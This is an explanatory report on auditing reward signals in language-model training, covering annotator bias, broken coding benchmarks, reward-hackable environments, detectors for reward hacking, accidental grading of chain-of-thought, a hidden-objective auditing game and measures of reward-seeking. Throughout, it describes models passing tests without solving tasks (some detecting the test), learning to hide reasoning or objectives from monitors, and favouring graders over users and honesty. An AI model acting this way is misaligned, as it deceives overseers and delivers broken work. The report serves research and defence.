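Even a complete description of annotators' choices would not show whether they reflect real preferences. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators under time pressure rely on superficial features, unsure annotators must choose anyway, and exchanges such as greetings may not evoke any preference. The paper recommends offering an "unsure" option and tracking how often annotators use it.

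*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people who have worked for hours under distressing conditions may judge answers differently than when rested, perhaps favouring those that offer immediate comfort. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their judgements may shift together. Suppose rested annotators choose the comforting answer 50% of the time, strained ones choose it 70% of the time, and strained annotators supply 60% of the labels. The data will show a preference of 62%, and collecting more labels will make that figure more precise without removing the bias. Measuring agreement between annotators won't expose the shift, because the strained annotators have shifted in the same direction.

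This hypothesis comes with an audit plan, but the researchers have not tested it on any data. Their planned pilot would examine finished models instead of annotators. It would collect answers to 200 prompts from three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open-weight model saved at successive stages of training, and check whether software can reliably measure the answers' emotional style. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a change in style after preference training could have many causes. They say a causal test would need either a controlled experiment or records that companies keep private, such as each annotator's choices over time. They also note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from preference ranking.

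A company with its own annotators could run a simple version of the test by showing them the same pairs early and late in a shift, in random order, and comparing their choices.

### Tests that misjudge solutions

A test suite used as a grader can fail a correct solution or pass a wrong one. The best-documented cases come from evaluation sets, which developers use to measure a model's ability, not to train it. But many training sets for programming have the same format (a description of a problem in real software, the code, and hidden tests), so the same faults can occur in training.

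OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a set of 500 such problems. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention.

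The sample contained only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. Selecting problems that a model fails also biases the search towards overly strict tests, because if a test is too lenient, the model passes and the problem never enters the sample.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set, and then audited it. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. In one review of the flagged tasks, software agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, counting 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the set). In another, five engineers examined each flagged task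 and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the set, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. That gap matters if such agents are used to check training data, where lenient tests reward unfinished work. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. If one in ten of those was broken, the engineers' total would rise to about 40%.

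Overly strict tests cause a different problem in training. If every attempt at a task fails, all the rewards are the same and the policy learns little. If one attempt passes because it happened to use the required function name, training rewards a lucky guess. Memory can also help a model pass. In the first audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model recalled a required parameter from the software's release notes.

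### Environments with exploitable scoring

A training environment also includes the files, tools and permissions that a policy works with. Typically, the fault in an environment is that a policy can earn full marks without doing the task. Some checks look for this before any model attempts the task. To find inconsistencies, the tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) runs fixed software checks and has language models compare the parts of a task's definition with each other. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives an agent tools to run code and inspect files, and uses it to audit 168 benchmarks.

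Another approach is to try to exploit the environment. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem, then ran them. A patch that passes may still be a correct fix, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the human-written reference fix. First, software checked whether the changed lines were essentially identical. If not, a second language model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and recorded any difference in behaviour. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

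These results are for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each Sonnet 5.5 row covers three runs, with the average in brackets where Rajan gives one.

| Attacking model | Tasks with a passing patch | Tasks counted as hackable | Difference on an input the problem describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 to 33 | 28 to 29 (57.8%) | 9 to 12 (21.8%) |
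| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference fix hidden | 22 to 28 | 14 to 18 (32.0%) | 3 to 7 (10.2%) |

Without the comparison, the audit with Sonnet 4 would have reported 14 hackable tasks, 3 of them false alarms. Hiding the reference fix from the attacker made this problem worse. Fixing a small bug is often the shortest way to pass the tests, and 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing patches were then the reference fix itself.

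The 57.8% figure needs some caution because a patch that differs from the reference only on an unusual input may be a reasonable alternative solution. The last column is a better guide to serious faults, though it may miss some.

The share of hackable tasks also varies a lot between sets. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version, but when Rajan gave an attacker a single attempt at each of 100 tasks sampled from that version, 23 were hackable. A more persistent automated attack on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 61 scientific computing tasks, failed on every task.

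These are mostly evaluation sets, but Rajan also examined data used to train a model. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open-weight coding model, was fine-tuned on 5,016 recorded attempts that had passed their tests. Rajan took 873 attempts whose patches weren't identical to the reference fix and ran each patch alongside it. Of these patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the problem described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the differences and judged that 6.9% of the 873 patches were wrong fixes, even though they had passed the tests. The other differences were either harmless, such as a change in ordering, or unclear. Some of the wrong fixes detected the test and behaved correctly only there.

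In a second training set, the same procedure gave a rate of 5.4%. Both rates would be slightly lower across all attempts, because the samples exclude patches that match the reference exactly. No person checked the labels. A second model reviewed the first set and agreed on most of the wrong fixes but added others, so the rate there could be as low as 6.4%, counting only fixes both models labeled wrong, or as high as 10.5%, counting fixes that at least one did.

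Rajan relied on running code because judge models proved unreliable at a closely related task. Language models wrote new tests to block the known exploits, and a judge decided whether each test would work. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running code, 30 were wrong.

### Spotting exploits in transcripts

Developers can also look for cheating in transcripts of what a model did. This finds only faults that a model has already exploited, but it can cover environments too complicated to attack one by one. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 5,021 transcripts and asked whether each contained reward hacking. Among the models tested on all the sources, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best, with an accuracy of 93.4% and false alarms on 2.2% of honest transcripts. GPT-5 Nano had an accuracy of 75.3% and raised false alarms on 35.3% of honest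 transcripts.

Those accuracies come from a benchmark in which hacking is common. If about half of its transcripts contain hacking, Gemini detects roughly 89% of the hacks. If a training run produced 10,000 transcripts and 100 contained hacking, Gemini would catch about 89 of them and raise about 218 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its reports would be correct. GPT-5 Nano would raise about 3,500 false alarms.

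Detectors also performed worse on the transcripts that most resemble modern training environments. Of the detectors tested on every source, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two sources where models used tools over many steps than on the others, mainly because they missed more hacks. For tampering with the test environment itself, five of the six models had accuracies between 54% and 79%, although the benchmark has at most 43 such transcripts. Quan and colleagues warn that the sources differ in many ways, so tool use may not have caused the drop.

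A detector could produce fewer false alarms by requiring more evidence. HackDetect, from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), requires a judge model to show that a run exposed information it shouldn't have, that the tested model used this information, and that using it affected the score. It then checks the judge's answer against the transcript and the grader's output. A model that only opened a file containing the answer wouldn't meet all three conditions.

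Such checks can have a large effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking.

### Private reasoning that reached the graders

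Even a sound grader can do harm if it receives the wrong text. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If a grader receives this reasoning and lowers the reward when it finds such signs, the model may learn to leave them out without behaving any better. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from graders.

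In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had accidentally received the models' reasoning. It had built a system that automatically detects this error and used it to scan past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (records of individual attempts).

OpenAI showed a draft of its account to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and added information the reviewers requested. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI gave two main reasons for believing the error had done little damage: access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of how informative the reasoning is stayed fairly constant during the affected training.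 OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant as a check and found no effect on that measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Graders with and without access to the reasoning disagreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If small prompt differences change 3% of verdicts, a 1% effect from the reasoning could go unnoticed.

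As an example of a specific effect, the reviewer describes a model that mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and loses reward only in those trajectories. The model could learn to stop mentioning this goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed equally informative. Such mentions would appear in about 15 trajectories per million across the run (the reviewer wrote 150, apparently by mistake). The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that these models had learned to hide something of this kind.

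OpenAI's experiments suggest that this much training isn't enough to change several other properties of the reasoning, but OpenAI did not test rare admissions like this one. It also did not disclose the total amount of training, for commercial reasons. The reviewer found the account reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI, but not convincing for anyone who suspects it of cherry-picking evidence.

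Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. About 8% of episodes in Claude Mythos Preview's training exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised the company and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI's later disclosure shows that outsiders can tell little about such errors before a developer searches its own records.

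The same critique suggests two checks that take little effort. In the first, someone reads 100 random examples of exactly what the graders receive. If 8% of all examples contain the model's reasoning, the reader has a more than 99.9% chance of seeing at least one. At 1.5%, the chance is about 78%. An earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of episodes, and reading 100 examples would catch an error that rare at most 1% of the time. The second check is a software scan, which would have to cover about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 0.01% of them.

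The second check is a perturbation test, in which the auditor changes only the reasoning in a recorded trajectory, scores the trajectory again, and sees whether the reward changes by more than the grader's usual variation. The test can also catch a grader that receives a summary of the reasoning, which a search for the original text would miss. Redwood Research guesses that a process for catching most faulty environments before training would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks to set up.

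OpenAI's lasting remedy is the scanner, which Redwood Research hopes will prevent a recurrence. The scanner can't remove what the released models have already learned, and developers sometimes train later models on the outputs of earlier ones, which is probably how goblins spread.

### Which parts of a reward model audit carry over

An auditor can change one thing and compare the rewards wherever the scorer can be run again. Wang and colleagues' measure $R(A)$ works unchanged for a grader with a rubric, since the auditor can add a flattering sentence to an answer and compare the total scores. For a test suite, $R(A)$ becomes the change in the pass rate. The corrections for testing many hypotheses apply to every component. With preference data, the auditor can only fit a reward model and test that model, which makes it hard to separate the annotators' preferences from errors in the fit.

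For code, but not for tone or helpfulness, an auditor can often replace the judge model with a reference solution and a way to run it. This gives more reliable answers, though the reference may contradict the task's description. Rajan found 15 harmless differences in which the accepted patch followed the description more closely than the reference did.

Average effects are less useful for auditing environments than for auditing reward models. A reward model's bias towards lists matters roughly in proportion to its average effect on the score, but a policy that finds one reliable way to cheat can repeat it in every attempt at that task. The auditor therefore has to search for the worst case, and what the search finds depends on how capable the attacking model is. In Rajan's audit, Sonnet 5.5 found more than twice as many hackable tasks as Sonnet 4 in the same set. An environment therefore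 needs a new audit whenever a more capable policy is about to train in it, whereas a fixed test of a reward model needs rerunning when the reward model changes.

Reward model audits don't include a check for errors in the connections between components. An auditor who writes the prompts and responses for a test also decides what the scorer sees, so the test can't reveal whether a training run sends the scorer something else. Auditors can find such errors only by checking the inputs recorded during training.

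## Do audit results predict what the trained model will do?

The most direct test is to train policies with several audited reward models and see how the policies behave. Each reward model needs a separate training run, so even the larger of the two experiments below used only 17 reward models.

### Ten audited reward models

Zang and colleagues chose ten of the 26 reward models they had audited on RM-Bench's chat items. Five had a low risk in the audit, meaning that altered prompts and responses barely reduced their confidence in the right answer, and five had a high risk. The researchers used each reward model to train two policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. All the policies started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. One policy in each pair trained on ordinary prompts. The other trained on prompts with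 the audit's prompt changes, such as typing errors and stray links, and extra instructions steered it towards responses with the audit's response changes, such as Markdown structure.

GPT-5 was then told to compare the two policies' answers to 100 prompts on logic, accuracy and depth alone. Each reward model's win rate was the share of comparisons won by the policy from the disturbed training. Reward models with a higher audited risk generally had lower win rates. Spearman's rank correlation between the two measures was −0.881, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

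Picking reward models from the two ends of the range makes a strong correlation easier to get. Suppose an audit can separate the five good models from the five bad ones but can't rank the models within each group. If every low-risk model then beats every high-risk one, the correlation averages −0.76, and it reaches −0.88 or stronger by chance about one time in ten. So the experiment is good evidence that the audit separates robust reward models from fragile ones. It is much weaker evidence that the audit can distinguish between two similar models, which is usually what a developer needs when comparing a new version with the previous one.

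The policies also trained on the audit's dataset, with the same kinds of perturbation, so the result may not carry over to other prompts. Each perturbed policy competed only against its unperturbed counterpart, so a reward model would score about 50% whether its two policies were equally poor or equally excellent.

### Benchmark scores and the policies that follow

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with their results in use. They first tested best-of-16 sampling with the open-weight model Tulu 3 8B SFT, on prompts from seven test sets. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on the seven sets, so it accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in results. The benchmark's factuality items were the best predictor overall, and its mathematics items predicted results in mathematics and coding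 especially well.

With reinforcement learning, however, higher benchmark scores helped only up to a point. The researchers used PPO to train the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results on nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1. Very weak reward models led to worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that roughly matched a comparison model at 60.3.

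Some reward models with even higher benchmark scores did worse. Training often failed to improve the policy if the reward model came from a different line of models (a Llama Instruct model scoring a Tulu policy, for example). Results were also worse when the reward model had learned from a different collection of prompts than the policy trained on. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, and advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. For the same reason, an audit of a downloaded reward model can't reliably predict training results unless the auditor knows which policy will train against it.

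Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, which found that the variance of a reward model's scores on the policy's own responses also affects training. For example, two reward models could both always score the right answer above the wrong one, the first by 0.01 points and the second by 0.5. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the Tulu experiments, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^{0.2}$, or 1.2, under the first model and by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, under the second.

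These experiments provide little evidence about bias itself. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so if a policy began to pad its answers or flatter users late in training, the reported score might not reflect it.

### How much of a bias reaches the policy

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a preference in a reward model and measured how much of it the policy picked up. Their aim was to detect whether an AI company trains on documents it promised not to use. The auditor puts a rare marker in some documents and gives good ratings to answers about them that contain an odd pattern, such as a short string of emojis. If the company trains on these exchanges with the documents included, its reward model learns to favour the pattern when the marker is present.

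The researchers simulated 100 training runs on a question-answering dataset. Half of the runs included the documents, with planted examples making up 1% of the data. The researchers then measured how much the marker raised each policy's probability of producing the pattern, and found a faint effect. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without the documents, the test detected 67% of those trained with them, with an uncertainty range from 33% to 77%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning weakens a reward model's biases instead of amplifying them.

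This apparent contradiction with the formula for the optimal policy arises because real training only approximates that optimum and can only reinforce what the policy produces. If a policy produces a pattern once in 100,000 responses on average, a run of 50,000 responses has a 61% chance of never containing it, however highly the reward model scores it.

The policy can matter as much as the reward model. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" either with helpful, safe answers that kept mentioning "AI" or with poor or harmful answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses by quality, and 20 people surveyed had similar preferences. The "AI" answers usually won because they were better, but the data recorded only that they had won. A reward model trained on this data learned to give higher scores for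 the keyword itself. Adding the keyword to an otherwise similar response raised the score in 76.9% of pairs.

PPO with this reward model raised the share of responses mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%. The researchers then used the same preference data to train reward models for two ordinary policies, in which the keyword had no link to quality. At the checkpoints with the best answers, the share had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. An audit that found the preference for "AI" would have predicted the direction of all three changes, but not their size.

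### When a counterfactual test gives the wrong forecast

Hahm and colleagues also found a case in which an audit gets the direction wrong. They tested four published reward models unrelated to their preference data, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,000 pairs of similar responses with and without the keyword. All four tended to score the version with the keyword lower. Skywork's model scored the "AI" version higher in only 24.2% of pairs, and 4.5 points lower on average. In Wang and colleagues' notation, $R(A)$ was about −4.5, so their search would not have counted the keyword as a bias.

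The researchers then used the four reward models for best-of-N sampling with the policy they had built. The share of chosen responses that mentioned "AI" rose with N under all four. Skywork's model gave the policy's own responses an average score of −6.3 when they contained the keyword and −37.4 when they didn't. The keyword still lowered scores, but the responses without it were so much worse that the penalty had little effect on selection.

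An invented example with smaller numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose good writing is worth 4 points, mentioning "AI" costs 1 point, and the policy writes these responses:

| Response | Share of responses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Well written, mentions "AI" | 45% | 3 |
| Well written, no mention | 1% | 4 |
| Badly written, mentions "AI" | 5% | −1 |
| Badly written, no mention | 49% | 0 |

Adding the keyword "AI" to any response lowers its score by 1, so $R(A) = -1$. Yet responses that mention "AI" average 2.6 points, while the rest average 0.08. Half of the policy's responses mention "AI" before selection. Best-of-16 selection raises that share to 85%, because only 15% of batches contain a well-written response without the keyword.

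The counterfactual test still predicts what happens under stronger optimisation. By the formula for attributes in the section on goblins, ideal training would raise the keyword's share to 90% with $\beta = 1$ but reduce it to 0.2% with $\beta = 0.1$. With enough optimisation, the small penalty makes good responses without the keyword more common than good responses with it. This requires the policy to write some good responses without the keyword during training.

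The effect depends entirely on the link between the keyword and quality. When Hahm and colleagues built a policy whose "AI" answers were only slightly better than its others, best-of-16 sampling still raised the share of "AI" answers from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when there was no real difference in quality.

They created these links on purpose, and say it is an open question whether the problem arises in ordinary training. A mild version seems quite likely, because attributes of text rarely occur independently. OpenAI's goblins may be an example. The company's simple comparison of scores could not separate the effect of goblins from that of playfulness in general, but it would have been a better predictor of what the policy would learn than a counterfactual test.

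A developer can make this kind of forecast before training by running best-of-16 on the starting policy for several hundred prompts and checking whether an attribute is more common among the winners than among all responses. In the example above, this would show the rise from 50% to 85% whatever the value of $R(A)$. But best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely, while reinforcement learning can increase its probability by a much larger factor.

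The same samples show which attributes the policy produces at all. Wang and colleagues concede that a policy may never produce some of the biases they found, such as triple spaces. A developer could reasonably give such a bias lower priority than one that already appears in 5% of the policy's answers. Dropping it entirely would be rash, because later fine-tuning data or a new base model may introduce it.

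### Planting a fault to see who finds it

All these experiments start with a known attribute and test what training does with it. In a real audit, nobody has a list of the faults or can tell how many the auditors missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale with simulated scores, and Anthropic did it with a whole language model for the auditing game mentioned at the start.

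Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, even where it is unsuitable, and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, that described these biases as findings of a study at Oxford. In further training, they rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases and for not admitting it.

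Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had about three days, and the fourth had about two. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the reward model biases and list more than 90% of those biases. The hours below show how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the biases.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
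|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Autoencoder features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found | 14+ | 70+ |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The third team prefilled answers with a fake private scratchpad, saw repeated references to reward models and an Oxford study, and searched the data for such terms. It had the model's weights but never used them. All three successful teams found the synthetic documents, which made up 0.01% (roughly 450) of a collection of 4.5 million texts.

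Access to the training data seems to have been the deciding factor, though a comparison of four teams of different sizes and backgrounds can't prove it. The fourth team, which didn't have the data, identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours. Marks and colleagues believe it could in principle have succeeded, because the model would describe the study in detail when asked about it by name. But without the data, the team had too many explanations to rule out, including the simple one that someone had trained the model directly on each odd behaviour.

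The data also made the game easier than most real audits would be. Some of the documents stated the fault outright, but there is no such document when a reward model has learned to favor padding. The fastest team could have replaced the autoencoders in its solution with a semantic search of the data, which looks for texts with a similar meaning. The game was harder in another way, because the researchers had trained the model to hide its objective, and ordinary reward model biases aren't deliberately hidden.

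The public copy made by Sheshadri and colleagues suggests how much depends on that training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then used pairs of preferred and rejected responses in place of reinforcement learning. Before the model learned to conceal its objective, automated questioning regularly got it to mention the reward model biases. Afterwards the rate fell to almost zero, even when the questioner knew the objective. Asking the model to complete a third-person description of the assistant revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of attempts on Anthropic's original, but essentially never on the copy.

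An autoencoder still had one feature that was active both when the copy exploited various biases, from unnecessary decimal places to film recommendations, and when it processed the documents about them. In the original Llama model, though, the same feature mostly responds to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual meaning. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a new game and aren't sure the feature would have led a team to the answer.

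### When a model pursues the reward itself

The strongest evidence against predicting behaviour from an audit is the five biases left out of the reward in Anthropic's game. The simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalised them, but the trained model exploited them because its training documents described them. A perfect audit of the reward would have found the other 47 biases without predicting these five behaviours. The model had learned to do whatever reward models supposedly like, which is more general than the habits it was rewarded for.

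*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward-seeking" for cases where a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what that grader supposedly rewards. In one example, a late training checkpoint from OpenAI answers 4 when a user asks for a random odd number but stray text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones.

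To measure the tendency, the researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, fine-tune two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite content. One set of documents states that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) while the user or developer prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. If $f$ is the use of comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, then

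$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with the user has a negative gap. It matters that the grader and the user have opposite preferences, because a model told only that graders like comprehensions might assume users like them too and use them for that reason.

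Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap grew over the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. They also checked the measure on models with a known disposition. After Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to hack its rewards, its average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. (The 33 points belong to the unmodified model, so some sensitivity to graders was there already.)

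The tendency affected honesty as well as coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early one's on whether the documents described a grader that rewards honest failure or one that rewards finishing the task by any means.

This changes which faults in a grader deserve attention. If a model has only learned habits, a fault that was never rewarded in training does little harm, and the auditor can concentrate on what the policy writes. But a reward-seeking model may act on a fault it has never been rewarded for exploiting, as soon as it encounters information about that fault. Repairing the grader may not undo the damage either. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour might only update what the model has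 learned about the grader and leave the underlying tendency intact. Good results in later tests are then weaker evidence, because the model may behave well only where it predicts that a grader will reward it.

Nobody knows how common this is in released models. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and the documents were false and written for the experiment. Højmark and colleagues cite indirect evidence from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though the model may not have acted on that awareness.

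Audit reports might also teach models about reward model biases. The documents that taught Anthropic's model about the fictional biases imitated published research on reward models, and real audits now appear on the internet, where developers collect training text. No experiment has yet shown that real reports have this effect, but a developer could sensibly filter its published findings out of its own training data.

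## What does a routine audit cost, and what infrastructure does it need?

An automated search of one reward model takes roughly $1,000 of language model calls at current prices. Paying people to review the findings can easily cost that much again, as can leaving computers idle while a training run waits for the results.

### The price of one batch of comparisons

To test an attribute, one language model edits a response, the reward model scores both versions, and a judge model compares them. The number of pairs is

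$$\text{pairs} = \text{attributes} \times \text{prompts} \times \text{rewriters}.$$

For example, 16 attributes, 64 prompts and 3 rewriters give 3,072 pairs. Suppose the judge uses 1,500 input tokens (words or parts of words) for each pair, including its instructions, and 200 output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each verdict costs half a cent and the whole batch costs about $15.

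Anthropic's *Pricing* gives exactly these rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5. With other models on the same price list, the batch would cost:

| Judge | Price per million tokens read / written | 3,072 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, half-price batch processing | $1 / $5 | $7.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $15.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Wang and colleagues' judge) | $3 / $15 | $23.04 |
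| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $30.72 |

The way the judge works can affect the cost as much as the choice of model. Showing it each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the response it sees first, doubles the cost. Letting it write 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict triples the cost. With both changes, the Sonnet 5.5 batch costs $92. Haiku would be much cheaper, but a developer should first check on a sample that its verdicts match people's.

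### The price of a whole search

Testing 16 attributes that somebody has already named is the cheap part. Wang and colleagues' five-round search tests many more. According to the settings in Wang and colleagues' appendix, the first round tests 64 attributes on 16 prompts each. Each later round tests up to 80 attributes (16 survivors and 64 new variations) on 32 prompts. Only one model does the rewriting during the search, to save money. Assuming one response per prompt, each topic needs

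$$64 \times 16 + 4 \times 80 \times 32 = 11{,}264$$

edited responses. If the reward model's scores eliminate 40% of the attributes in each round before the judge sees them, the judge compares about 6,760 pairs.

For the rewriting, assume that a model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives the price of GPT-5.6 Luna as $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, after an 80% cut in July 2026. Each rewrite then costs $0.0008, less than a sixth of a verdict from Sonnet 5.5. A budget for all 20 topics would look like this:

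| Step | Rewrites | Verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rounds of search, one rewriter | 225,280 | about 135,000 | $856 |
| Validation of 10 attributes per topic, 64 prompts, 3 rewriters | 38,400 | 38,400 | $223 |
| Final test of 17 attributes, 250 prompts, 3 rewriters | 12,750 | 12,750 | $74 |
| Total | 276,430 | about 186,000 | about $1,150 |

The 64 validation prompts and the token counts are assumptions. The judge accounts for 81% of the total, which fits Wang and colleagues' remark that judge calls were their main expense. The total would be about $1,620 at Sonnet 4.5's prices, or about $3,000 if Sonnet 5.5 used 1,000 tokens of reasoning per verdict.

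The budget leaves out the reward model's computing time and the much smaller number of calls that propose and merge attributes. *Features as Rewards*, discussed below, prices an hour on an H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, at $2.40. At that rate, a full day on one chip would cost $58 and allow about a third of a second for each of the 276,430 edited responses. That should be ample for a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

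*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports similar costs for a similar project, an automated search for biases that language models act on but do not mention. The search covered seven models and three datasets and found 52 statistically significant biases for about $5,000, or $97 each. The budget above works out to $115 for each of the ten biases that Wang and colleagues confirmed.

That project also saved about a third of its costs by stopping some tests early. Without early stopping, the search would have cost about $7,500. The software stops a test and accepts the bias if the first pairs show an overwhelming effect. It also stops if the remaining pairs are very unlikely to produce a significant result. Checking results repeatedly normally produces more false positives, so the method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it as data accumulate.

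### Compared with a training run

*Features as Rewards* (2026) gives the cost of collecting rewards for the first 300 steps of a reinforcement learning run with 32,768 responses per step. The project's own reward system took 12.43 hours on 128 H200 GPUs and cost $3,818. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro check every response with web searches would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees.

So a $1,150 audit costs less than a third of what scoring cost in this run, not counting generating responses and updating the policy. This is mostly because the run scored 9.8 million responses, while the audit needs about 186,000 verdicts. The runs that produce leading commercial models are presumably much larger, but the audit's cost depends on the number of topics and attributes, not on the length of the run.

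Leaving those 128 chips idle while people read the findings could cost more than the audit itself. Together they cost $307 an hour, so a day's wait would waste about $7,400. A developer can avoid most of this by starting the audit as soon as the reward model is ready and scheduling other work on the chips in the meantime.

### Human time

People still have to filter the search's list of findings by hand. Wang and colleagues also recommend inspecting the edited responses, because a fault the search describes may be a special case of a broader one, as happened with invented quotations from officials.

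As a rough illustration, suppose an engineer spends half an hour on each of 17 candidates, and annotators then compare 50 pairs for each of the ten that remain, at two minutes per pair. That takes 8.5 hours of engineering and about 17 hours of annotation. At $100 an hour for engineering and $60 for annotation, the review costs about $1,850. This is more than the model calls cost, and it won't fall when token prices do.

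### What makes the cost grow

Cost is proportional to the number of topics, so searching 200 topics instead of 20 would cost about $10,800, not counting the final test. A developer might well need that many, because 20 handwritten topics cover little of what people ask a chatbot, and a bias can be strong on one topic and reversed on another, as with triple spaces.

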